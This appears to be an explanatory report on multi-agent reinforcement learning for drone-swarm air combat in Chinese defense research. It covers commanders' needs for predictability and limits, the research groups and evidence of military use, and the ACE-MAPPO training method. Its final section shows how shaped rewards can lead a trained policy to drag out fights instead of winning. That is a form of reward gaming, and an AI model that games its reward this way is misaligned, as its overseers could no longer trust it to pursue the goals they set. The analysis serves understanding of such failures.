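# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for swarm tactics in Chinese defense research

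## What is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what must a commander know before using a swarm trained by it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several computer programs at once, by trial and error, in a shared environment. The programs may be teammates, opponents or both. They try moves and receive a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts them so that the score tends to rise. Researchers developed much of the method on video games and other simulated tasks. Chinese universities, defense institutes and arms companies now apply it to air combat, with each program flying one simulated aircraft or drone through many mock battles.

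One intended use is the drone swarm, a group of aircraft that coordinate among themselves with little moment-to-moment direction from people. Training can produce tactics that no engineer wrote, so a staff officer cannot look them up in the code or ask their author what they are for. The open papers describe research and do not show what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has fielded. Still, any commander with such a swarm would have to decide what to find out about it before launching it.

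### Two drones against two

Suppose two blue drones meet two red drones in a simulator. Each blue drone is an agent. At every time step it receives an observation, which includes its own position and speed, whatever its radar has picked up, and perhaps a message from its partner. It then takes an action, such as turning, climbing or launching a missile. The rule that chooses an action from an observation is called the policy, and is usually a neural network. The simulator then moves all four aircraft forward and returns a reward, a number on a scale the designers chose. They might give 10 points for a red drone shot down, subtract 10 for a blue one lost, and give nothing for the rest. The episode ends when one side is gone or time runs out, and then a new one starts.

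At first the blue drones fly more or less at random, mostly to no use, but occasionally they score by accident. The training procedure then changes the network slightly to make the actions that led to the score more likely, and over many episodes the drones come to repeat those actions regularly. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the aim as the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A drone can therefore learn to pass up a poor shot now for a better position later.

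An untrained policy rarely scores a kill, so rewarding only kills gives it little to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as turning toward the enemy, a practice called reward shaping. They may also have to balance several aims. Gorton and colleagues mention fuel and other resources, risk, and careful use of sensors to avoid detection. Designers express all of these aims as numbers in the reward, and training then raises the total whether or not those numbers capture what the designers meant.

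### Several learners at once

If only one blue drone were learning and the other three aircraft flew fixed routines, the same action in the same situation would lead, on average, to the same result, so the drone could build on its experience. When both blue drones learn, this is no longer true. Blue 1 may find over a thousand episodes that a dive to the left works well because Blue 2 tends to climb and draw the enemy's attention. Then Blue 2 learns something better than climbing, and the dive starts to fail even though Blue 1 hasn't changed.

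Specialists call this non-stationarity. *Mava* (2021), a paper on a software library for MARL, attributes it to training methods that treat every other learner as part of the environment. Many algorithms also store past episodes and learn from them again, but these records can go out of date as the other agents change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) lists this difficulty alongside the exponential growth of the possibilities to search. If each drone can choose from ten actions, two drones have a hundred combinations at every step and ten drones have ten billion.

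Another difficulty is dividing a shared result fairly among the learners, which is called the credit assignment problem. When Blue wins, both drones receive the team's reward. If Blue 1 did all the work while Blue 2 flew in circles at a safe distance, training has encouraged Blue 2 to fly in circles. The *Survey of Recent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Utilizing Centralized Training* (2021) lists this among its challenges as the "lazy agents" problem. Rewarding only the drone that fired the missile doesn't solve it, since Blue 2 may have been the decoy that made the shot possible, and a drone that is never rewarded for acting as a decoy will learn to stop doing it. The problem gets worse when the drones cannot see each other, because a drone may then be rewarded for something its partner did out of sight.

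The usual remedy is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the simulator holds the state of the whole battle, so the designers add a network, called the critic, that receives every agent's observations and actions. The critic estimates how good each agent's action was given what the others did, and those estimates guide the changes to each agent's policy. After training, the designers remove the critic, and each drone acts on its own observations. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, places this approach between methods that use central control in both training and execution and methods that use it in neither.

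How much the central view helps depends on the task. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained separately learned much more slowly than those trained with a central view, and never became good, on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which small teams of units fight in a strategy video game. The paper still describes the choice as a tradeoff, because separate training can reduce some of the instability.

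A drone that acts on its own observations appeals to military users because it can keep operating when an enemy jams its link to headquarters. The drawback is that once the critic is gone, no part of the swarm has information about the whole situation. To an observer, the swarm appears to follow a plan, but its coordination comes only from how the drones' separate policies fit together.

The red drones also need a controller. If they follow a script, the blue side may learn little beyond how to beat that script. In self-play, the designers instead give the red drones a current or earlier copy of the blue policy, so the opposition improves along with the learner, without a human teacher. Designers often keep a store of older versions, called an opponent pool, because a policy that meets only its latest version can lose the ability to beat earlier ones. The Google DeepMind program AlphaGo and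 its successors made self-play famous in board games, and Gorton and colleagues suggest that such successes helped draw air combat researchers toward machine learning. But the board in Go is the same in training and in a match, while a swarm that has fought only versions of itself may meet an enemy who fights quite differently.

### Scripted and learned swarms

In the older way of programming a simulated fighter, engineers ask pilots and other experts how they would act, model their answers, and write the model as rules. Gorton and colleagues give the example of an interception written as a behavior tree, a branching diagram that the program runs through at every time step. One branch matches the other aircraft's speed, another matches its altitude, and a third steers through a series of subgoals. They also give a rule in near-plain English, "IF enemy in pursuit AND close, perform jink",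 where a jink is a sudden evasive turn. An officer who has never programmed can read that rule, disagree with it, and have it removed.

Writing such rules is slow, and expert knowledge can get lost when interviews are turned into code. The rules also produce rather stiff behavior. In pilot training, simulated opponents are so predictable that instructors have to control much of their behavior by hand, though a commander may value that predictability.

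A neural network contains no written rule for jinking. Gorton and colleagues describe its rationale as implicit. The small network they use as an illustration has three inputs, two inner layers of four nodes each, and two outputs. If every node connects to every node in the next layer, there are 36 connections, each with a numerical weight set by training. No single weight stands for "enemy close" or "turn"; the behavior comes from all 36 together. Networks for air combat are far larger, and reading every weight would not tell a person why the network behaves as it does.

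Most armed forces have little experience with this. Cummings (2026) wrote in a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems is still rules-based, although significant efforts to bring in neural networks are under way.

A swarm can behave unpredictably even when each drone follows readable rules. Twenty drones with three short rules about spacing and pursuit, for example, can still get in each other's way in ways no one foresaw. SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned European policymakers that swarms in general pose challenges to human control. Designers can also combine the two approaches, using a script to decide when a learned policy takes control. If they freeze the policy's weights before use, it stops learning, and testers can run the same policy as often as they like. Even then, some policies can make different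 moves in the same situation, because the network gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

### To predict, to understand and to bound

Two of the three things a commander needs are predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if it does so for intelligible reasons. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is a standard treatment of both. The two terms were already common in debates on autonomous weapons, but in *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the report, UNIDIR complained of "significant ambiguity" about what they meant and said it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a sufficient level of either.

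Predicting a swarm means foreseeing, to some degree, what it will do in the conditions of a given mission. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) carried a statement from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasting "unpredictable" autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable path. A commander can reasonably ask what range of outcomes to expect from a swarm, how often each occurs, and how often things go wrong, but not for the flight path of every drone. Even that forecast needs a margin for error. Holland Michel's follow-up study for UNIDIR, *Known Unknowns* (2021), called the ways in which autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

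Understanding a swarm means knowing why it acts as it does. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the operators' grasp of how a model functions and why it makes certain decisions. Explainability is a sufficient technical account of how the system arrives at its decisions, without every calculation. Marijan also asks whether a commander needs to understand how each node of the system connects to the others. That seems unlikely to help. A commander can use a tactical reason, for example that Blue 2 climbs because red's missiles lose speed when they climb after it. This reason also indicates that Blue 2 will stop climbing when it faces a missile that does not lose speed.

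Bounding a swarm means setting limits that it will keep whatever its policies would otherwise have it do. The fullest list of such limits comes from a UN group of governmental experts (GGE), which has spent three years working on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit the use of these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The draft lists limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. It would also require that people be able to deactivate the weapon in good time, and that the system not significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during use, without human intervention.

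A swarm can meet any one of these demands and fail another. Suppose testers run 10,000 episodes and the blue drones split up, one high and one low, in 9,900 of them. The staff can forecast the split with some confidence without knowing what causes it. That forecast is reliable for missions that resemble the tests. If the cause is a quirk in how the simulator represents red's radar, the split may not happen against a real radar, and the staff could not have learned this from the 9,900 cases.

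A policy's behavior can also be easy to explain but hard to predict. For example, a policy may vary its evasive turns at random because an enemy who can guess the next turn can hit the drone. Commanders want their own side, but not the enemy, to be able to predict what the swarm will do, and these goals conflict.

Or suppose a swarm carries two missiles in total and must stay inside a 20-by-20-kilometer box for fifteen minutes. No one may be able to predict which drone will fire, or from where, but these limits bound the worst case. That could make the swarm acceptable to use over empty sea, but not with an airliner inside the box.

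A commander may also be able to predict what a swarm will do without being able to limit it. Tests might show that the blue drones regularly chase a fleeing opponent out of their assigned area, while nothing on board can stop them. If designers subtract points for crossing the boundary, the drones will cross it less often in training, but they may still cross it. Separate, ordinary code that overrides the policy at the boundary comes much closer to a firm limit, provided that the drone can determine its own position.

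The diplomats have treated knowledge of reasons as the most dispensable of the three. An early version of the experts' text called for effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for the weapons. The phrase was gone by January 2026, and Human Rights Watch urged the group to restore it in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). The draft final report restored the four requirements. ICRC (2026) interpreted them, together with the ban on effects that no one can anticipate and limit, as putting the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice. In September the group adopted a final version without the four requirements, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

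One surviving requirement is that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", as the group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described it to delegates, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Understanding an effect in this sense is closer to predicting it than to knowing why it happens. China welcomed the report's adoption. In November, WFTV reported, the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. The law of war applies to a swarm's attacks in the meantime, but each armed force must decide for itself how much of the swarm's reasoning a commander has to know.

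## Who in China does this research, and how close is it to military use?

Chinese work on MARL for air combat comes from PLA universities, civilian universities with long-standing defense ties, state arms companies and ordinary academic institutes. These groups often publish together, so an author's employer is only weak evidence of what the work is for.

### The research groups

The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha and the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an are both part of the PLA, so their research has a direct military tie. *Scalable Pursuit–Evasion Game for Multi-Fixed-Wing UAV Based on Dynamic Target Assignment*, a paper about groups of drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), chasing one another, lists Air Force Engineering University's Aviation Engineering School as its first affiliation. It combines target assignment, which decides which pursuer goes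 after which evader, with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a decision into levels. Typically, one network picks a goal and another works out how to fly toward it. However, an engineer at a military school may be working toward a degree or a promotion, and a combat unit may not have asked for the result.

Beihang University in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an are civilian institutions, but they belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close links to the armed forces and the arms industry. Northwestern Polytechnical's research catalog includes *Multi-agent hierarchical policy gradient for Air Combat Tactics emergence via self-play* (2021), by Sun, Piao and colleagues. They trained simulated fighters by self-play because, they said, expert knowledge of air combat is expensive and hard to obtain. Their algorithm handles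 discrete choices from a short list and continuous ones, such as how hard to turn, at the same time. They also claimed that new tactics emerged which surpassed the level of experts.

A paper from Beihang's catalog shows why the word "swarm" in a title is a poor guide to the method. In *Distributed UAV Swarm Confrontation Decision-Making Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2025) began with two equal groups of identical drones. They used an ordinary algorithm to assign each drone one enemy, which turned the battle into a set of duels. They then trained a policy for a single drone in a single duel, using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous controls. To prevent collisions, they added a formula that treats nearby aircraft as if they repelled each other. By this report's definition, the work is reinforcement learning but not MARL,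 because the drones learned only how to duel and people wrote the rules that coordinate them.

Among the state arms companies, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) builds military aircraft, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars, communications equipment and other electronics. CETC's Key Laboratory of Data Link Technology and Xi'an Jiaotong University produced *Multi-Agent Confrontation Game Based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A data link is the radio connection through which aircraft share what they see, so the laboratory has an obvious interest in how drones cooperate. The paper's method is MARL in the full sense. The researchers modified the multi-agent version of DDPG, which uses a central critic during training, to handle more drones and produce policies that hold up against a strong opponent. The catalog entries for this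 paper and the one by Sun and colleagues list no grant, so they don't show who paid for the work.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body, runs the Institute of Automation and many other institutes. Its university worked with Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and two other universities on a survey of the field by Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2024). *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information* divides a swarm battle into assessing the situation, inferring the enemy's intent, planning the mission and choosing maneuvers. This division comes from the decision cycle of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel whose ideas armed forces around the world teach. Although the survey is about combat, its authors and funding are civilian. Its funders include a National Key Research and Development program, which is a civilian source of state money.

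Some civilian universities also work for the PLA under contract. Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* counts fourteen public defense contracts that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won in 2023 and 2024 to develop or maintain AI-related systems. One of the university's tasks was to make drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

The career of Haibin Duan, a Beihang professor, spans most of these categories. *无人机仿鸟群协同控制发展现状及关键技术* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review of drone control methods modeled on bird flocks, lists Duan as a coauthor and gives an address at the PLA's Army Engineering University for its corresponding author. *基于指数平均动量鸽群优化的多无人机协同目标防御*, a paper by Duan, Tong and Liu on defending a target with several drones, includes CETC among the listed affiliations. But *仿鹰鸽捕食逃逸行为的多无人机分组对抗博弈方法* (Tong, Duan and Wei, 2024), a related paper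 on drone combat by Duan and two Beihang colleagues, reports funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a national AI program. The same foundation gave a young scientist's grant to another Beihang researcher, Yongbin Sun, for a project that *对抗环境下仿生物群体智能的无人机集群自主控制* (Beihang University, 2025) describes in its title as autonomous control of drone swarms in adversarial environments. Because a civilian foundation funds work like this, a civilian grant is weak evidence that a project has a civilian purpose.

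### The hawk-and-dove simulation

Sun and Duan probably also helped create the best-known Chinese swarm simulation. The Wall Street Journal described it in *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* (January 24, 2026), an article on Chinese swarm work based on patents, research papers and military procurement notices. Engineers at Beihang simulated a fight between two groups of drones. The defenders picked out the most vulnerable attacker, as a hawk does with its prey, and the attackers dodged as doves do. In a test with five drones on each side, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the research in April 2024.

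The research behind the newspaper's story suggests that the drones did not learn their tactics through practice. A reader could easily think they did, because the newspaper wrote that the engineers "trained" the defenders and that the attackers "were taught" to dodge.

The newspaper's most likely source is *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (Ruan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a Beihang paper that sets hawk-like defenders against pigeon-like attackers (Chinese uses the same word for pigeons and doves). Its flight model has six degrees of freedom, meaning that each simulated drone can move along three axes and rotate around three. This fits the newspaper's remark that the simulation represented flight more realistically than other animal-inspired models. The match is not certain, because the abstract mentions neither the five-on-five test nor the 5.3 seconds.

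In that abstract, the researchers say they devised the defenders' attack tactics and pursuit strategies, inspired by how hawks hunt. They modeled the attackers' movement on how pigeons fly home in a group. Another piece of software converts commands for a simplified drone, which accelerates in any direction it is told to, into commands for the six-degree model. The abstract contains nothing about rewards, training episodes or reinforcement learning. If this is the right paper, people wrote the behavior of both sides by hand, including the rule that defenders attack the weakest drone, and the software did not learn it through simulated battles.

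Duan's group had used written rules for this kind of fight before. He is a co-inventor of Beihang University's 2021 patent *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method*, in which 50 blue drones try to find and strike a base that 50 red drones defend. The method fills in a payoff matrix, a table giving the value of each combination of red and blue tactics, and then calculates a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for choosing among the tactics.

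In a smaller example with invented numbers, Red can guard the north or the south side of its base, and Blue can attack either. When Red guards the correct side, it stops 80 percent of attacks in the north and 60 percent in the south. When it guards the wrong side, it stops 20 percent. If Red guards the north with probability p, its chance of stopping a northern attack is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and its chance of stopping a southern one is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.4, so Red should guard the north 40 percent of the time. It will then stop 44 percent of attacks whichever side Blue chooses.

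Finding that answer doesn't require practice battles, and an officer can check every step. But knowing the method does not reveal Red's next move, as with randomly varied evasive turns.

In a 2024 paper, Tong and colleagues use another branch of mathematics, differential game theory, in which equations describe how both sides move from moment to moment. Suppose J is the time a hawk needs to catch a pigeon, so the hawk wants J small and the pigeon wants it large. The solution, called a saddle point, is a pair of strategies, h* for the hawk and g* for the pigeon, for which J(h*, g) ≤ J(h*, g*) ≤ J(h, g*) for any other strategies h and g. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Again the tactics follow from equations that people set up, without trial and error.

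The paper by Duan and colleagues uses pigeon-inspired optimization, a search procedure in which the "pigeons" are candidate solutions to a mathematical problem. The procedure moves them toward better solutions much as real pigeons fly toward home. The name does not mean that any drone in the simulation behaves like a pigeon.

Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University who specializes in autonomous systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the hawk-and-dove work was a relatively minor advance, unlikely to attract much attention in the United States. But he thought it showed that Chinese researchers were working seriously on algorithms that could "win at a specific game" in a tactical setting, in this case attacking and defending a resource. His reading seems fair. The flight model is a practical choice because an air force can't use tactics that require impossible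 turns.

The 5.3-second win has received more attention than it deserves. A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers about 106 meters in that time, so the result must depend heavily on how far apart the two sides started, how fast each could fly and how close a defender had to come for the simulator to count a kill. One fast win under a single set of conditions does not show how the defenders would do under others.

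### What the public record can establish

A research paper is good evidence that its authors could make a method work under the conditions they describe, which for most of the papers above means in a simulator. It is much weaker evidence of what the PLA intends to use, because academics publish for their own reasons and the armed forces are likely to keep their most useful results secret. The open literature may therefore include many ideas that no unit will ever adopt and leave out some that units are testing now.

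Patents are also weak evidence of working systems. The Wall Street Journal found that military-affiliated Chinese universities and defense companies had received hundreds of patents for swarm intelligence in recent years. According to BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*, the newspaper's data showed more than 930 Chinese filings since 2022, against 60 by US engineers. But an application is only a request for protection, and even a granted patent does not mean that anyone has built the invention. The inventors on Beihang's 2021 patent simulated their hundred-drone battle in MATLAB, a common engineering program, on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Nor are all 930 filings MARL projects, because "swarm intelligence" covers both behavior that drones learn and behavior that programmers write. Much of the Chinese work that the newspaper described adjusts algorithms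 modeled on ants, sheep, coyotes or whales.

Tenders, or invitations for companies to bid, come closer to the military because the PLA writes them itself. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggested to the researchers that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. They found no request for a major weapons system.

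Two of the requests concern swarms. One was for a system that would coordinate autonomous machines and "support typical deep reinforcement learning algorithms", meaning reinforcement learning with neural networks. The other was for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. The first is the closest these documents come to a PLA request for the methods this report describes, but a system that can run such algorithms has not necessarily been used to train a swarm, and it may never be used outside a simulator.

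The absence of a clear order for a learned swarm is also inconclusive, because Probasco and colleagues largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles for a later study and couldn't access classified requests. The documents they used are no longer online, and they withheld citations to individual documents because the material is sensitive, so outsiders will find it hard to check the wording.

Sam Bresnick, one of the three, told The Wall Street Journal that a tender shows what kind of technology Beijing is interested in, but not that the PLA has bought the system or ever will. His example was a 2024 request for a mobile unit that would project deepfake videos onto buildings by laser and direct painfully loud sound at people. He compared it to a "fever dream" of Chinese ambitions for military AI.

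An award notice is stronger evidence than a tender because it names the organization the PLA chose to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and identified 1,560 organizations among the winners. This supports the view that the PLA draws on far more than its traditional suppliers. But a contract can still fail or end with a prototype, and a notice about "AI" or "swarms" may not show whether the software learns.

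Footage of real drones in flight also doesn't show how they are controlled. State television has shown the truck-launched Swarm 1 system and said that several trucks could together launch up to 200 drones able to divide up tasks such as reconnaissance and strikes. That description doesn't identify what divides up the tasks, which could be scripts, a learned policy or operators on the ground. The number of drones doesn't indicate which method is used. In 2015 one pilot controlled 50 drones at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and a Chinese state company broke the record the next year. According to The Wall Street Journal, those early swarms could do little more than fly together at a set distance.

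No public evidence shows that the PLA has fielded a swarm running a MARL policy. The papers show that researchers inside and close to the armed forces train such policies in simulation, and the tenders show that the PLA has asked for at least one system able to support reinforcement learning. To establish that the PLA has fielded such a swarm, an outside analyst would need something like a contract for a learned controller and evidence that a unit had received it, or a technical account of a swarm already in service. Secrecy could explain the lack of such evidence, so its absence does not prove that no such swarm exists.

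There are also engineering reasons to doubt that the step is short. Bradley told The Wall Street Journal that drones do not yet perceive their surroundings well enough to locate one another. They depend almost entirely on radio, which an enemy can jam. Better AI could help them track one another, but engineers struggle to find enough data to train it reliably and to combine a learning system with the human-designed systems that control the rest of the aircraft. The PLA still has strong reasons to keep trying. Analysts told the newspaper that jamming in Ukraine had reinforced the PLA's interest in drones that carry out orders on their own, and it has long worried about the competence of its commanders, who have not fought a war since the late 1970s.

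## How is a team of aircraft trained to fight in simulation?

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, May 2026), from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents a system for training two uncrewed aircraft to fight two others beyond visual range. The system, ACE-MAPPO, extends Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization (MAPPO), a standard MARL algorithm. ACE refers to an adversarial curriculum, which chooses training opponents of a suitable strength, and an evolutionary search, which tries out altered copies of the policy.

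The simulated battle area is 200 kilometers from north to south and 100 kilometers wide. The blue pair starts near the southern edge and the red pair near the northern one. Each aircraft starts with four missiles, at an altitude of 3 kilometers and a speed of 180 meters per second. A missile hit destroys an aircraft, and so does touching the edge of the area. A side wins by destroying both enemy aircraft or by having more survivors after 15 minutes, and equal numbers make a draw. Two aircraft flying straight at each other from the northern and southern edges at their starting speed would take a little over nine minutes to meet, so the approach can take up much of an episode.

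### The battle as a formal model

Li and colleagues model the battle as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov process, the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. The process is partially observable because no aircraft observes the whole state, and decentralized because each aircraft chooses its own action. They write the model as ⟨N, S, {Oⁱ}, {Aⁱ}, P, O, {rⁱ}, γ⟩.

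| Symbol | Meaning | In this battle |
|---|---|---|
| N | The agents | The two blue aircraft |
| S | The possible states of the whole battle | Everything the simulator tracks |
| Oⁱ | The observations agent i can receive | Lists of 19 numbers |
| Aⁱ | The actions open to agent i | Ten commands |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both agents' actions | The simulator's rules of motion and combat |
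| O | The rule that turns a state into observations | The part of the simulator that computes the 19 numbers |
| rⁱ | The reward of agent i | A weighted sum of three terms |
| γ | The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | Li and colleagues give no value |

The red aircraft are not among the agents. Blue cannot control them, so their behavior is part of P, along with the flight of the missiles. If the designers give red a different policy, P changes, and blue faces a mathematically different problem. The best blue policy against one red opponent may therefore do badly against another.

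The goal of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]. The sum adds up the rewards rₜ at all time steps t, γᵗ makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over random outcomes. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 3.7.

### Nineteen numbers and ten commands

Each blue aircraft receives 19 numbers at every step. Eight describe the aircraft itself: three position coordinates, speed, pitch, roll, yaw and the number of missiles left. Another six give the nearest enemy's distance, direction, relative speed, altitude difference, closing speed and aspect angle, which indicates whether the enemy is flying toward the aircraft or away from it. The last five describe the nearest incoming missile: its distance, direction, approach speed and altitude difference, and a flag that is 1 if there is such a missile and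 0 if there isn't.

Each aircraft's observation includes nothing about the other blue aircraft, the farther enemy or a second missile. The policy chooses from the current observation alone, so it can't use earlier information about an enemy that was nearest a minute ago. Both aircraft run the same network, so any division of work between them must come from differences in their observations, such as their positions, or from chance. If both have the same nearest enemy, neither has direct information about whether the other has already fired at it.

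During training, the critic can favor behavior that suits a pair, but each aircraft can carry it out only to the extent possible with its own 19 numbers. *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, gave each aircraft six numbers about its teammate.

The policy outputs one of ten commands: fly straight, turn left, turn right, climb, dive, accelerate, decelerate, weave from side to side, perform a notch, or launch a missile. In a notch, the aircraft flies at right angles to the threatening radar, which then has trouble distinguishing the aircraft from the ground behind it. Ordinary flight-control software carries out each command. Li and colleagues chose this short list so that training could focus on tactics instead of the details of flying. As a result, the policy learns only when to use the weave and the notch, which were designed by people.

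### How MAPPO adjusts the policy

MAPPO uses centralized training with decentralized execution. Its critic uses the full state s to compute V(s), an estimate of the discounted future reward. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the average squared difference between these estimates and the returns that followed.

The critic's estimates make it possible to judge a single action. MAPPO computes how much better a step turned out than the critic had estimated:

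δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic's estimate was 100 before a turn and 110 after it, and the turn itself brought a reward of 0.2. With γ at 0.99, δ is 0.2 + 108.9 − 100 = 9.1, so the turn went well. The benefit of a good turn may also appear several steps later, so MAPPO adds the later differences with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ at 0.95, the next step's difference counts for 94 percent of its value and the one after that for 88 percent. The total, Â, is the advantage estimate. A positive Â means the policy should choose this action more often in this situation, and a negative one means less often.

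How much more often is the job of the "proximal" part of the algorithm. The network gives a probability for each of the ten commands. Call the new probability of the chosen command, divided by the old one, ρ. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the recorded steps:

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. Li and colleagues give no values for ε, γ or λ, so the numbers here are examples. In the table below, ε is 0.2 and the old probability of launching a missile is 0.10.

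| Â | New probability | ρ | ρÂ | Clipped ρ × Â | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Raising the probability of a launch that turned out well improves the formula's result only until the probability reaches 0.12, and lowering the probability of one that turned out badly improves it only until the probability falls to 0.08. In the bottom row, the network has made a bad launch more likely, so the formula keeps the full penalty, which pushes the probability back down.

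The limit keeps each change to the network small because one launch is weak evidence. The missile may have hit by luck, and a large change could worsen the aircraft's behavior in other situations. Small changes probably also make it easier for several aircraft to learn at once, since each aircraft's partner behaves much as it did before the update.

Standard MAPPO discards its records after an update because an older policy produced them, which wastes the simulation time spent generating them. Li and colleagues instead store whole engagements and give each one a priority. Half of the weight goes to the average size of the advantage estimates, 30% to how high the total reward was compared with the rest of the store, and 20% to whether the engagement came from the evolutionary search. Training samples high-priority engagements more often but counts each of them less to correct for the uneven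 sampling. Li and colleagues call the result approximately on-policy, meaning that the records still roughly match the policy being trained.

They added the evolutionary search because small adjustments can leave a policy stuck in a simple routine. Every 20 episodes, the software makes five copies of the network with random changes to the weights and a push toward less predictable choices. Each copy, and the original, fights ten engagements. If the best copy's average team reward is more than 5 points above the original's, the software moves the original's weights part of the way toward the copy's:

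θ ← (1 − τ)θ + τθ_elite

With τ at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 in the original and 0.70 in the copy becomes 0.52. τ falls as training goes on, so the search has less influence later.

### When shaping competes with winning

All of this machinery raises the reward, so a great deal depends on what the reward pays for. Li and colleagues combine the final result with two shaping terms:

r = 0.3 × result + 0.4 × advantage + 0.3 × threat

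The result term is +1000 for a victory, −1000 for a defeat and 0 for a draw, and it arrives only at the end. The other two apply at every step. The advantage term (a different quantity from the advantage estimate Â) is

(1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D_max)

where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and the line to the enemy, d is the distance to the nearest enemy, and D_max is a reference range. It is largest when the aircraft is close to an enemy and flying straight at it. The threat term applies when a missile is approaching and equals −exp(−d_m/D_safe), where d_m is the missile's distance and D_safe is a reference safety distance.

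If an aircraft's nose is 30 degrees off the target at half the reference range, its advantage term is (1 − 30/180) × e^(−0.5), or about 0.505. The weight of 0.4 reduces that to 0.202. If a missile is also approaching at half the safety distance, the threat term is −0.607, or −0.182 after weighting, and the total for the step is about 0.02.

If the aircraft turns to fly at right angles to the enemy, as it might in a notch, its weighted advantage term drops to 0.121. The turn therefore immediately lowers the reward by about 0.08 per step, and is worthwhile only if it keeps the missile farther away or prevents the loss of an aircraft.

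The advantage term is never negative, so every extra step in the air adds reward, while a victory ends the episode and stops this reward. Whether winning still yields the most reward depends on the number of steps, and Li and colleagues do not say how long a step is. As an illustration, if a step lasted one second, a 15-minute episode would have 900 steps, and the weighted advantage term could add up to as much as 360 without discounting, compared with 0.3 × 1000 = 300 for a victory.

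No aircraft could reach 360, because it would have to point straight at an enemy at zero distance throughout. An aircraft that holds an angle of 30 degrees and half range for the whole episode earns a reward of about 182. One that flies the same way and wins after 300 seconds earns 61 plus 300 for the win, so winning is clearly better.

With shorter steps, the same reward formula and weights give the policy no incentive to finish the fight. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open simulator for air combat and uses steps of 0.4 seconds in its test scenarios. At that rate, 15 minutes is 2,250 steps. An aircraft that never wins collects a total reward of about 455, while one that wins after 300 seconds collects about 452.

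Discounting can make the imbalance worse. With one-second steps and γ at 0.99, a victory in the last second is worth only about 0.04 at the start of the episode, while the advantage rewards could be worth up to 40. The evolutionary search does not correct the imbalance, because it also ranks the copies by total reward. A copy can gain 5 points before discounting from 25 extra steps of good pointing.

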